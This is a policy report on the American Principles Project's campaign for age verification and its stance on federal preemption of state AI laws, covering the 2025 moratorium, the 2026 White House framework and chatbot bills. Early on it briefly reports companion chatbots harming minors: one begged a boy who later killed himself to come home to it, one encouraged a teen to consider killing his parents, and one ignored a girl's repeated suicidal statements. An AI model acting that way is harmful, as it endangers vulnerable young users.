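# The American Principles Project's campaign on AI chatbots and child safety

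## The organisation, its leaders and its case on technology

The American Principles Project (APP) is a socially conservative advocacy group in Arlington, Virginia. Robert George, a legal scholar at Princeton University, and Frank Cannon, a political strategist, founded it in 2009, and Terry Schilling has been its president since 2020. APP first became known for opposing national school standards, same-sex marriage and transgender rights. In the early 2020s it joined the groups urging states to make pornography websites check their visitors' ages. By 2026 it wanted Congress to require similar checks for AI chatbots, and it had endorsed two bills on chatbots and minors, the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act. Its endorsement of the CHATBOT Act appears in a collection of supporting statements from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

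The argument is mainly about companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate friendship, romance or another emotional relationship with the user. Users return to talk to a character that seems to care about them. The American Principles Project's press release *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026) describes these systems as ones that "simulate human-esque emotional interactions". Public alarm grew out of individual cases. The Fulcrum, a US news and opinion site, recounts the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after a conversation in which a chatbot had begged him to come home to it. In another case, a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to consider killing his parents. Such cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often it does.

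Age verification requires a service to establish whether a user is an adult before granting access. The user might show government ID, or an outside firm might confirm the user's age from a face scan or transaction records. "Age assurance" is a looser term that can cover checks as light as a parent's statement that a child is old enough.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can write a national standard and forbid states to add to it, or it can set a federal floor that states may exceed. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 was blunter than either, since it would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. In its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the proposals included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate struck out the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (GW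 Regulatory Studies Center, 2025).

### A lobby for the family

George founded APP to represent "21st-century conservatism", Princeton Alumni Weekly reported in 2011, when the group sponsored a Republican presidential forum in South Carolina. In its early years, APP campaigned state by state against the Common Core school standards and for a time promoted a return to the gold standard. It turned its focus to the family after the 2016 election. Opponents of abortion and defenders of gun rights had won policy by building organisations to win elections, and APP's leaders concluded that the pro-family groups, as social-conservative organisations like theirs call themselves, had nothing comparable. American Principles Project's *Our Mission* says the group wants families to have more influence in Washington than any other interest, and that it works towards this chiefly through election campaigns.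 Schilling told the Daily Signal that Washington had Big Pharma, Big Tech and Big Oil, "but there's no big family" (Bluey, 2021, *Why Families Are Key to Saving America*).

APP credits its issues, especially women's sports and transgender policy, with winning the battleground states for Donald Trump in 2024, but offers no evidence for this. In the 2022 midterms, its political action committee spent close to $16 million on advertising about transgender issues, and many of the candidates it favoured lost.

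The organisation is small. The older American Principles Project's *History* page refers to its "small size and budget", and in 2024 it took in $3.86 million and spent $4.38 million. Its political action committee is bigger. ProPublica's *American Principles Project Pac* lists receipts of $9.24 million and spending of $9.19 million for the 2024 election cycle, with one notice for $1.76 million filed the day before the election. Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, major Republican donors, gave the committee $3.2 million between 2020 and 2022, and APP's chairman, the hedge-fund manager Sean Fieler, has given more than $1.3 million. None of these figures lists technology work separately, so the cost of the AI campaign is unknown. APP also has a representative on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition concerned with AI's effects on children and workers. According to Fox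 News, the alliance as a whole expected to spend at least eight figures in 2026.

### Schilling and Schweppe

Schilling, the president, and Jon Schweppe have made most of APP's public comments on technology. Schilling issues the statements and writes for conservative outlets, while Schweppe does the policy work. Schweppe became policy director in December 2014. According to his APP biography, *The Washingtonian* included him in its list of influential people in policy in 2022 and 2023 for his work on Big Tech.

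In March 2025 Schweppe left for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to become senior policy adviser to its chairman, Andrew Ferguson. The trade publication MLex, in *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025), called him APP's former policy director. But in his financial disclosure form, published by ProPublica as *Jonathan Schweppe*, he undertook to take unpaid leave from APP for the length of his federal employment. Weingarten (2026) reported on 10 February 2026, in *‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC*, that he had returned to APP, where he is now senior advisor.

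Schweppe was therefore a government official while Congress fought over the moratorium in the spring and summer of 2025, and APP made its case that year without its main author of technology policy. Neither the disclosure form nor the biography lists what he worked on at the Commission, so neither supports crediting him with its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots.

### Pornography websites

APP developed its approach to technology in the campaign for age checks on pornography websites. Schweppe and Parshall (2023) explained it most fully in *How States Can Protect Kids from Online Pornography*, a brief for state legislators. Craig Parshall was APP's senior adviser on civil liberties. The brief starts from two Supreme Court cases, *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004). In both, the Court accepted that government has a compelling interest in keeping pornography from children,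 but ruled against a federal law that burdened adults' speech too heavily. Schweppe and Parshall thought both cases were wrongly decided, but they still saw room for a narrower law that checks a visitor's age and then lets adults through.

APP also supported laws requiring phones and tablets to come with a pornography filter switched on, but Schweppe and Parshall were open about their tactical reasons for pursuing age verification first. Device makers and internet providers had powerful lobbies that had already stopped filter bills in some states, whereas the pornography industry had little support in any legislature. Age-verification laws also put the duty on the company distributing the material, and Schweppe and Parshall argued that it made sense "from a political order of operations standpoint" to go after the source first.

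Eight states had passed such laws by November 2023, but on the brief's evidence they were not working well. Pornhub had adopted Louisiana's identity check and withdrawn from four other states. But when the *Virginia Mercury* tried 65 leading pornography sites that August, it found one using the required checks, ten blocked and 54 still open to anyone. A child could also use a foreign site, disguise the device's location, or turn off Google's safe-search setting and look at the images there.

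Schweppe and Parshall proposed heavier liability. Louisiana had added civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each day of violation, and up to $10,000 more per violation where a company knowingly failed to check ages. North Carolina let parents sue. APP wanted both civil penalties and parental lawsuits, as well as enforcement by the state attorney general. It also wanted to narrow the exemptions. Existing laws covered only sites where more than a third of the material was harmful to minors, which left out X, Instagram and TikTok. APP's model bill would have applied that test to individual web pages too. Search engines would have had to verify age before showing pornographic images, but not for ordinary searches.

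The brief nevertheless advised legislators to accept a weak law if a stronger bill would die in committee, since a later session could amend the weak law. It also argued for federal legislation because a state attorney general could do little about a website run from Romania. A year later, APP filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to leave the matter to the states as "laboratories of democracy" (American Principles Project, *APP Files Brief in SCOTUS Case Backing Texas Age-Verification Law*, 2024). The two positions are compatible if the states go first and Congress follows. Still, they suggest that APP cared more about getting age checks into law than about which level of government did it, which makes its later acceptance of a national AI standard less of a reversal than it might look.

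The case was *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which a trade association for the adult industry challenged the Texas law. In a Fox News interview, written up by Kornick in *Pro-family leader hails legal victory forcing porn sites to crack down*, Schilling said Texas had been "the crown jewel for us" and described years of meetings to build the coalition behind the law. APP led a rally outside the Court in January 2025, and the justices upheld the law that June. APP's share of the victory is hard to determine, because an ally and an opponent both place it in the campaign but neither measures its contribution. The Institute for Family Studies, an allied research group, lists APP as one of five organisations it worked with. *Who’s Behind Age Verification Legislation?*, from the Free Speech Coalition, calls APP a "virulent anti-LGBTQ pro-censorship organization" and quotes its boast of being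 a leading force behind age-verification laws.

### App stores, and the step to chatbots

By 2026 APP was ready to take on the companies it had earlier put off confronting. In March, *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year* (Schweppe, 2026) described its two priorities in Congress. The SCREEN Act would impose age checks on pornography websites nationwide. The App Store Accountability Act would require Apple's and Google's stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The second bill reaches much further because it covers apps of every kind, and so every adult with a smartphone.

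Schweppe conceded that the app store bill would probably face a constitutional challenge and that "Nobody knows how the Supreme Court will rule." He argued that the drafters had avoided singling out any type of content, and he thought courts might treat the bill as a matter of contract law and parental rights more than of free speech. He also cited a survey by the polling firm Cygnal in which 83 per cent supported checks by app stores and 81 per cent supported them for pornography sites. Cygnal surveyed likely voters, but an APP leaflet later described them as US adults. The questions mentioned the benefit to children but no drawback for anyone else, which tends to raise support.

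Critics object on privacy grounds, warning of a "Digital ID" system in which people must identify themselves to use the internet. American Principles Project's leaflet *Don’t Fall for Big Tech’s Latest Fake Talking Point About “Digital ID”* compares the check to a bouncer at a bar, who looks at a card and keeps no copy. Both bills forbid companies to keep the identifying data for longer than the check needs, and the government would hold none of it. This reasonably answers the fear of a central database. It does less for adults who would rather not show a document or their face at all, and the ban on keeping data protects people only to the extent that it is enforced. APP also argues that technology companies already collect far more about their users, which is true of many of them but is a weak reason to trust them with more data.

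APP brought most of this to its work on chatbots. The app store bill rests on the idea that a child's use of a product is the parent's decision, and that the company must make that decision possible. From its campaign for pornography laws, APP had learned to seek legal duties on companies, backed by penalties, and to distrust voluntary promises. It was hostile to Silicon Valley before the app store and pornography campaigns. In 2020 it published proposals to rewrite Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. When the White House published its plan for a national AI law in March 2026, Schweppe made age verification a condition of his group's continued support.

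It is less certain that the method suits chatbots. *Paxton* concerned material that is obscene for minors, but a companion chatbot can harm a child in a conversation that contains nothing obscene. The ruling therefore helps APP on sexual content but leaves the question open for other harms. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a Washington technology think tank outside the conservative movement, complains that many chatbot bills copy measures, such as age verification, that had already failed on social media.

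### The first statements on AI

APP's record on AI seems to begin in the second half of 2025. No statement on AI from 2024 has been found, and APP's items on age verification that year dealt with pornography websites. The earliest known press statement, listed in American Principles Project's *News & Press Releases* under 9 November 2025, is Schilling's response to Trump's call for uniform national rules on AI, titled "Federal AI Rules Must Include Child Safeguards".

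Schilling took a different line in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *America First AI puts families first*. It was published between July 2025, when the administration released the AI Action Plan he praises in it, and 10 January 2026 at the latest. He opens by asking who will control the changes AI brings, Americans or "a handful of tech titans entangled with Beijing". He then discusses a letter in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the White House to extend semiconductor subsidies to AI data centres, hardware producers and materials for the power grid. He takes no position on the request, but sees it as a sign that government policy will decide how AI develops.

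He then argues that families will share in the benefits of AI only if companies compete. He writes that when a few firms dominate, innovation slows, and small businesses and household budgets suffer. His example is Microsoft, which he accuses of censoring its search engine in China, working with companies linked to the Chinese military and sharing talent with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. He adds that regulators are examining Microsoft's cloud business over practices that raise costs for users, including the federal government, and that the company funded NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets and had marked conservative ones as unreliable. He says other large technology companies behave similarly but doesn't name any.

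In response, he wants the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the AI sector aggressively, watch for ties to foreign adversaries and stop dominant firms from shutting out newcomers. He also wants federal purchasing to favour American companies, tax incentives to reward research done in America, and supply chains tied to hostile governments to lose access to federal contracts. The purchasing rule fits poorly with his other proposals because Microsoft, as an American company, would benefit from it too.

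The article presents families as workers, consumers and taxpayers. Schilling briefly mentions children's futures and family privacy, but he does not discuss chatbots, age checks or state AI laws. He mentions OpenAI only for a letter it wrote.

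## The 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

Congress spent much of 2025 arguing over whether states could enforce their own AI laws, an issue Schilling's article did not mention. Republican leaders tried to block enforcement through the summer's budget bill and again through the autumn's defence bill. When both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order.

Suppose a state lets its attorney general fine any company whose companion chatbot holds sexual conversations with minors. Almost every draft of the federal ban would have changed what happened to that law.

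### From the House bill to the executive order

The House passed the first version on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. States could still have passed such laws, but *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, a Senate Commerce Committee release setting out opponents' objections, pointed out that they would have had little reason to. The House version exempted criminal laws, so states could still have prosecuted crimes involving AI. The chatbot law in the example relies on civil fines, so it could not have been enforced.

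Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, then introduced a nearly identical ban in the Senate, without the criminal exemption. Utah had recently extended its law on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the ban, warned in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Cruz's text could have overridden even that extension.

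Cruz soon had to change the ban because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but excludes measures unrelated to the budget. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants. The bill would add $500 million to a programme worth $42.5 billion, and in principle a state could have kept its chatbot law by giving up the money. The Center for American Progress argued that the new wording still amounted to a blanket ban and probably put the whole programme's funding at risk. A later edit limited the condition to the new money, but opponents feared that federal officials could still take back earlier grants.

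At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. It cut the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws, provided they did not place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. That condition could have nullified the exemption. To obey the law in the example, a company would have to filter its chatbot's replies and probably find out its users' ages. It could have argued in court that this was an undue burden, and the state would have had to show otherwise. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traced Blackburn's change of mind to a letter in which 130 organisations raised this problem. Cruz would not remove the wording, and she moved to strike the whole ban.

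Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99–1 vote for her amendment suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, then promised to bring it back. The Center for American Progress welcomed the result but blamed the defeat on bad drafting and the constraints of reconciliation, and warned that many senators still favoured a ban in some form.

In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, suggested adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Trump encouraged him. Scalise offered no official text, so it was never clear how the proposal would affect a chatbot law. He dropped the idea in early December, as MacKenzie reported for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against it.

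Trump signed his order on 11 December, with Cruz and the White House AI adviser David Sacks beside him. At the ceremony, he said AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out three days earlier. He added that only Congress could preempt the states, the Washington Examiner reported. The order instead puts pressure on states by directing the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws may also lose broadband money that isn't meant for building networks, according to the lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki (2025).

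Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about what the order meant for children. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told their law firm's clients that the order would not invalidate state AI laws on children. The Center for American Progress, in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, accused the administration of breaking its promise to exempt such laws. They disagreed because the order tells the officials drafting a federal AI law to leave state child-safety laws alone, but does not similarly protect those laws from lawsuits or their states from losing broadband money. The Justice Department could still sue over the example law, even though the proposed legislation would not override it.

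### One rule or fifty

Supporters' first argument for a ban was competition with China. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, told a House hearing in May that heavy-handed regulation would give China the lead in AI and that existing consumer laws already covered the technology, The Washington Times (2025) reported. If the country that builds the best AI gains a military and economic advantage, a delay caused by one state's law harms all fifty states. This argument is stronger against laws on training powerful models than against a rule about companion chatbots and minors, which would do little to slow training.

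The second argument was cost, because a large company can pay lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, while a start-up may have to spend money on compliance that it needs for its product. In a 9 June letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a coalition of business associations counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year in state and local government. That figure overstates the burden, since most bills never become law.

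The coalition had a stronger argument about how one state's law affects the others. Companies prefer to sell a single product nationwide, so they tend to build it to satisfy the strictest state, and people elsewhere get the restricted version even if their own legislature chose not to regulate. California has the largest market and most of the leading AI companies, so its legislature could in effect set national policy, including for Texans and Floridians, who have no vote there.

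Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that Democrats shared these worries. His strongest example was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had signed a major state AI law in 2024. Polis said the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", called on Congress to override it and endorsed the moratorium. Because he had signed the law himself, his request is strong evidence that the compliance problem is real. But the law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so it is a poor guide to the compliance costs of a narrow chatbot rule.

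The R Street Institute and its allies also tried to address fears that a ban would be permanent by proposing temporary preemption in their *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*. This would let Congress write lasting rules once people understood the technology better. Opponents replied that temporary bans tend to become permanent. Supporters of the moratorium often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model, but Congress passed that law as a three-year measure in 1998, kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

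Social conservatives had a simpler objection, that Congress had nothing ready to replace the state laws. Tutor (2025), in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, argued in the Daily Signal that the most promising efforts to protect children online were coming from the states and that a moratorium would paralyse them. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, wrote that Congress had not passed her Kids Online Safety Act, a law against unauthorised digital replicas or a privacy law, and that the states had every right to act until it did.

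The Institute for Family Studies made the same case to Trump in December, in a letter it published as *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). It introduced the letter with the example of a teenager who had told a Character.AI companion 55 times that she was suicidal. Her parents said the chatbot had never directed her to help. The institute and its co-signers accepted that a patchwork of laws might hold back innovation, but argued that removing state protections before Congress had passed strong federal ones would leave children without either.

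This is a good argument against the moratorium but a weaker one against a federal law that does protect children. The moratorium's opponents disagreed about whether such a law should preempt the states. Blackburn would accept preemption once Congress had passed her bills, while the December letter asked for a federal floor that states could exceed.

### The polls

Opponents of preemption relied heavily on surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, which was itself campaigning against preemption. In June 2025 the institute and the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about the moratorium. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent supported it. The margin of error for a sample of that size is roughly four points, far too small to account for the gap.

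The two organisations polled again in November, during the argument over the defence bill. They asked whether Congress should add to a military spending bill a provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, which gives no sample size, 57 per cent were opposed, 19 per cent in favour and 24 per cent unsure. The question left out the reasons for a uniform rule, and mentioning the military bill may have made the idea sound underhand. The institute also claimed majorities against preemption "across parties", but its own figures show no majority among Trump voters: 43 per cent opposed the measure, 25 per cent supported it and 32 per cent were unsure.

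Voters in a September survey were asked to choose between making chatbots safer for children and passing laws to advance and subsidise the AI industry, with preemption given as an example of such laws. They chose child safety by nine to one. Since a legislator could support both, the result is weak evidence of voters' views on preemption itself.

The institute's largest survey, of almost 6,200 Americans, tested whether the issue would affect votes. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 62 per cent thought states should be free to regulate AI, and about 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. The survey then described a candidate to each respondent, with party and position on AI assigned at random, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability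 for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation made little difference to Republican respondents nationally, but those in the six states the survey concentrated on reacted more negatively, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. Republican politicians therefore had more to gain from promising to protect children than from defending the states' right to regulate.

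### The Republican factions

The tech right, the investors, executives and officials who want AI built quickly under light regulation, had the stronger position in the White House. Sacks, an AI investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the December order gave him a role in drafting the proposed federal law. He wanted to help American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Character.AI, went further and called developing AI a moral obligation "to our children and to our future". When Toscano and Stone showed voters that statement without his name, 32 per cent agreed and 31 per cent disagreed. Shortly after the December order, Andreessen Horowitz sent Congress its own nine-part plan for federal AI policy.

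Leading the Future brought campaign money to the same cause. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In September 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman was helping to fund a super PAC that sought to preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future supports Democrats as well as Republicans. In April 2026, watchdogs and child-safety organisations urged five Democratic members of Congress to disavow its endorsement, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026).

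Free-market groups supported preemption too. Americans for Tax Reform, led by the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist, backed the Senate text, arguing that AI crosses state lines. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, welcomed the December order. *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood, 2025) emphasised the threat from state laws that "mandate ideological outcomes" in AI systems, a complaint that also appeals to conservatives who have no attachment to the technology industry.

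Republicans who opposed the moratorium had different reasons. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, collected their statements in June. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin objected on federalist grounds, saying "Let the states experiment." The activist Mike Davis feared that AI companies would ignore laws in Florida and Texas against censoring conservatives. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, by Blackburn's count.

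The pro-family groups blamed economic liberals in their own party. *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), an opinion article from the Institute for Family Studies, accused Republicans of returning to "old libertarian habits". The groups had started organising on chatbots before the House vote. On 12 May, *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids* (Lucas, 2025) reported that representatives of more than 50 organisations had signed a declaration on AI and children. The signatories included people from the Heritage Foundation and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, both conservative think tanks. Among other things, the signatories wanted companies to stop using humanlike companions to keep children engaged.

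### APP's own part

APP has no known public statement on the moratorium from the months when Congress was debating it. It did not sign the two large coalition letters that urged Congress in the last days of June to strike the provision, a later letter against reviving it, or the December letter to Trump. The Institute for Family Studies signed both June letters and the December one. How much APP spent on the moratorium, if anything, is unknown.

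The Tech Oversight Project's June newsletter, *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, names APP among the conservative signatories of a letter about Apple, not the AI moratorium. The signatories wanted Attorney General Pam Bondi to investigate whether Apple had lied in court during its case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*.

That June, APP endorsed the Open App Markets Act, a competition bill aimed at app stores, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. *App Store Accountability Act Supporting Organizations*, a list from Representative John James's office, also includes APP. APP was therefore working with Blackburn on one technology bill the same month she broke with Cruz over another.

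Schweppe was away at the Federal Trade Commission, which may explain some of APP's silence, but APP may also have been less hostile to a national rule than its allies were. Schilling's November statement called for child safeguards in federal AI rules, and Schweppe later described the argument for the moratorium as "fairly sound". He named Blackburn as a key figure in stopping it and did not claim a role for APP. APP joined its allies' organised opposition more visibly in March 2026, when Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) listed it as a member of the new Alliance for a Better Future, alongside the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections.

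## 2026: accepting a national standard in return for age verification

The White House published its plan for a national AI law, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 March 2026, three days before the Alliance for a Better Future launched. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that the White House's earlier AI documents set out strategy, while in this one it asked Congress for specific laws. The framework consists of recommendations and has no legal force. The first of its seven parts concerns children, and the last recommends that Congress override state AI laws. The other five deal with local communities (including electricity bills and fraud), copyright, censorship, barriers to innovation, and training for workers.

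### What the White House asked for

The White House wanted Congress to give parents tools to control their children's privacy settings, screen time, content and accounts. AI services that minors were likely to use would need features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and would have to meet age-assurance requirements, "such as parental attestation". A parent's statement could therefore be enough, with no document or face scan, and a child could get around that check by posing as the parent. The White House also told Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that might lead to excessive litigation, so parents might find it hard to sue a company that breached its safety duties.

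In return for these protections, states would lose any AI law that imposed "undue burdens". They could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They would still control where data centres are built and how their own governments use AI, and could still enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children.

That last exemption is narrow. A state could still prosecute someone who used AI to make child sexual abuse material, because making it is the same crime with any tool. But the earlier example, a state law that lets the attorney general fine any company whose companion chatbot holds sexual conversations with minors, applies only to AI. It is therefore not a law of general applicability, and it would survive only if it did not count as an undue burden. Cruz's 2025 compromise had failed over the same phrase.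 There was also reason to doubt that the White House meant to leave states much room. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House had already tried at least twice to stop state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida.

### Schweppe's terms

Schweppe endorsed the framework on social media the day it came out and explained why in an essay a few days later. He considered the rationale for the moratorium "fairly sound" and accepted its supporters' arguments about China, California and the cost to start-ups of fifty sets of rules. But he objected that voters wanted some regulation, especially to protect children. He did not object to states losing their powers as such, so a national law that protected children could satisfy him.

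He found those protections in the age-assurance clause, which he called "a federal age verification law". He quoted the clause again but stopped just before the words "such as parental attestation", which he had included when he quoted it earlier. He admitted that someone might quibble with the language but declined to do so himself. Calling the clause age verification was generous, because APP had spent years arguing for checks that a child could not pass by lying about their age, and a parent's statement need not involve any proof of age.

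As evidence that the White House shared his interpretation, Schweppe said that David Sacks had reposted his message of support, which had "explicitly read support for age verification into the framework". Nathan Leamer, executive director of the advocacy group Build American AI, had also shared it. "Age verification is in," Schweppe concluded. The repost did not commit anyone to including age verification in a bill, but it did make it a little harder for Sacks to disown the idea later. The essay makes most sense as an opening move in a negotiation, and Schweppe more or less presented it that way, saying "We just have to make deals."

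He then said the framework would keep the support of groups like APP as long as the final law included the SCREEN Act, the App Store Accountability Act and "some level" of protection for children using chatbots.

By March 2026, 25 states required pornography websites to check users' ages. The SCREEN Act would extend that requirement nationwide. The bill closely follows state laws of the kind the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*, so it has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. It would do little about companion chatbots, because most of them are not pornography sites.

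The App Store Accountability Act comes closer, because its age checks and parental consent rule for downloads would cover chatbot apps too. Its sponsor, Representative John James of Michigan, compared app stores to corner shops that must keep adult products from children. Four states had passed similar laws by March. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Interested Parties Memo PPI App Store Age Verification Survey* (2025) argues that such laws require companies to collect sensitive data about minors and impose heavy costs on small developers. The bill also leaves a gap for chatbots, because a child can open many of them in a web browser without downloading anything. Its consent rule does not regulate what a chatbot says after a parent has approved the download.

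Schweppe's conditions for accepting a national standard were therefore specific about pornography and app stores but vague about chatbots, even though chatbots were the only one of the three that the White House had set out to regulate. APP endorsed two stricter chatbot bills, the GUARD and CHATBOT Acts, but Schweppe did not make either a condition.

### What the polls measured

Schweppe cited two polls. In the first, which OnMessage conducted from 5 to 9 March, 81 per cent of likely voters favoured government guardrails on AI and 10 per cent thought companies should innovate without restrictions. He did not mention that the Alliance for a Better Future had released it. According to the alliance's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the choice was between safeguards "to protect consumers and children" and operating without restrictions. Few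 people would choose no restrictions over protecting children. The reported choice also did not cover whether Congress or the states should write the rules, so the result could be used to support either Schweppe's case for a national standard or the alliance's defence of state laws.

Cygnal conducted the second poll between 24 and 26 February. The Daily Wire's *Where Americans Stand On Forcing Age Checks For Porn Sites* gives the sample as 1,048 likely voters. Schweppe had called age checks one of the strongest issues "we've ever polled at American Principles Project", which suggests that APP paid for the poll. Cygnal asked whether people would support a federal law requiring adult websites to verify ages "so minors cannot access pornographic content", and put the app store question in the same form. Sixty-six per cent were strongly in favour of age checks for adult websites, compared with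 55 per cent for app stores. Neither question mentioned AI or the loss of state laws. The results show that age checks are popular, but nobody had polled voters on the trade Schweppe was proposing.

People can also support age checks without expecting them to work. Fortune (2026) reported on a February survey of 1,000 adults by All About Cookies, a digital safety website. In the survey, 79 per cent supported age verification for adult content, but 85 per cent doubted the current laws.

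### The alliance's terms

APP joined the Alliance for a Better Future in the same week that Schweppe published his essay. Brad Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass, chairs the alliance's policy council, on which nine organisations have seats. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he traces the alliance to a group chat that conservative AI policy specialists set up in the summer of 2025 to fight the moratorium. He does not list the chat's members, so his account is not evidence that APP took part in 2025. The alliance's present membership is also slightly unclear, because the launch release names the Heritage Foundation but the Daily Signal later corrected its own story to say that Heritage was not a member.

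Littlejohn summed up the group's principle as "no preemption without protection". Under this principle, Congress could override state laws only to the extent that it passed strong protections of its own. Until then, conservatives should keep passing state laws, for example to keep minors away from harmful AI companions. This too was an offer to trade preemption for protections, but Littlejohn and Schweppe differed over how much protection Congress had to provide and what would happen to state laws afterwards.

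In a December letter to Trump, the Institute for Family Studies, another member, had warned against removing state protections before strong federal ones existed. It had also asked for a federal standard that left states free to act on "future threats". Schweppe's conditions included no similar allowance for states.

### One chatbot law under three kinds of preemption

Whether APP's position conflicts with its allies' depends on what kind of preemption Congress chooses. Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, a technology policy group, distinguished three kinds in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026). He argued that the more state law Congress displaces, the more protection it owes in return.

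Suppose the state in the example also requires companion chatbots to check ages with an ID or a face scan. Congress, meanwhile, passes a law that accepts a parent's statement.

Under a federal floor, both state rules remain in force, and companies operating in that state must meet the higher standard. Children there keep their protection, but companies still face different rules in different states, which was the problem the White House wanted to solve.

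Conflict preemption overrides only the state laws that conflict with federal law. Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A company could obey both here by checking IDs everywhere. But the state's ID rule would still be at risk, because the company could argue that Congress had accepted parents' statements to keep the burden low and that requiring IDs defeated that purpose. The fines for sexual conversations would probably survive, since they serve the same end as a federal duty to reduce sexual exploitation.

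Field preemption bars states from regulating a subject at all, so both rules would be void even if the federal law did not mention sexual conversations. Thayer thought Congress could justify this only with a package containing both of Schweppe's bills, a duty of care for online platforms, and the GUARD Act's proposed right to sue chatbot companies.

Schweppe asked for half of that list. If Congress met his terms exactly and preempted the whole field in exchange, the state would lose its chatbot law and parents might get only a consent screen in an app store. The alliance's principle and the institute's letter would both rule that out. A federal floor would create no conflict between those groups and APP, and carefully written conflict preemption would create little. Schweppe's essay did not specify which form of preemption he would accept. His enthusiasm for "one big, beautiful federal standard"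 suggests that he could accept a broad one, but APP has not publicly committed to field preemption.

### Blackburn's bill

Marsha Blackburn released her own draft of a national AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House published its framework. The 17-title draft would ban companies from providing companion chatbots to minors and create a federal product liability standard for AI, under which state attorneys general and private parties could sue. It would also repeal Section 230 over two years. It includes the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, whose duty of care would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors.

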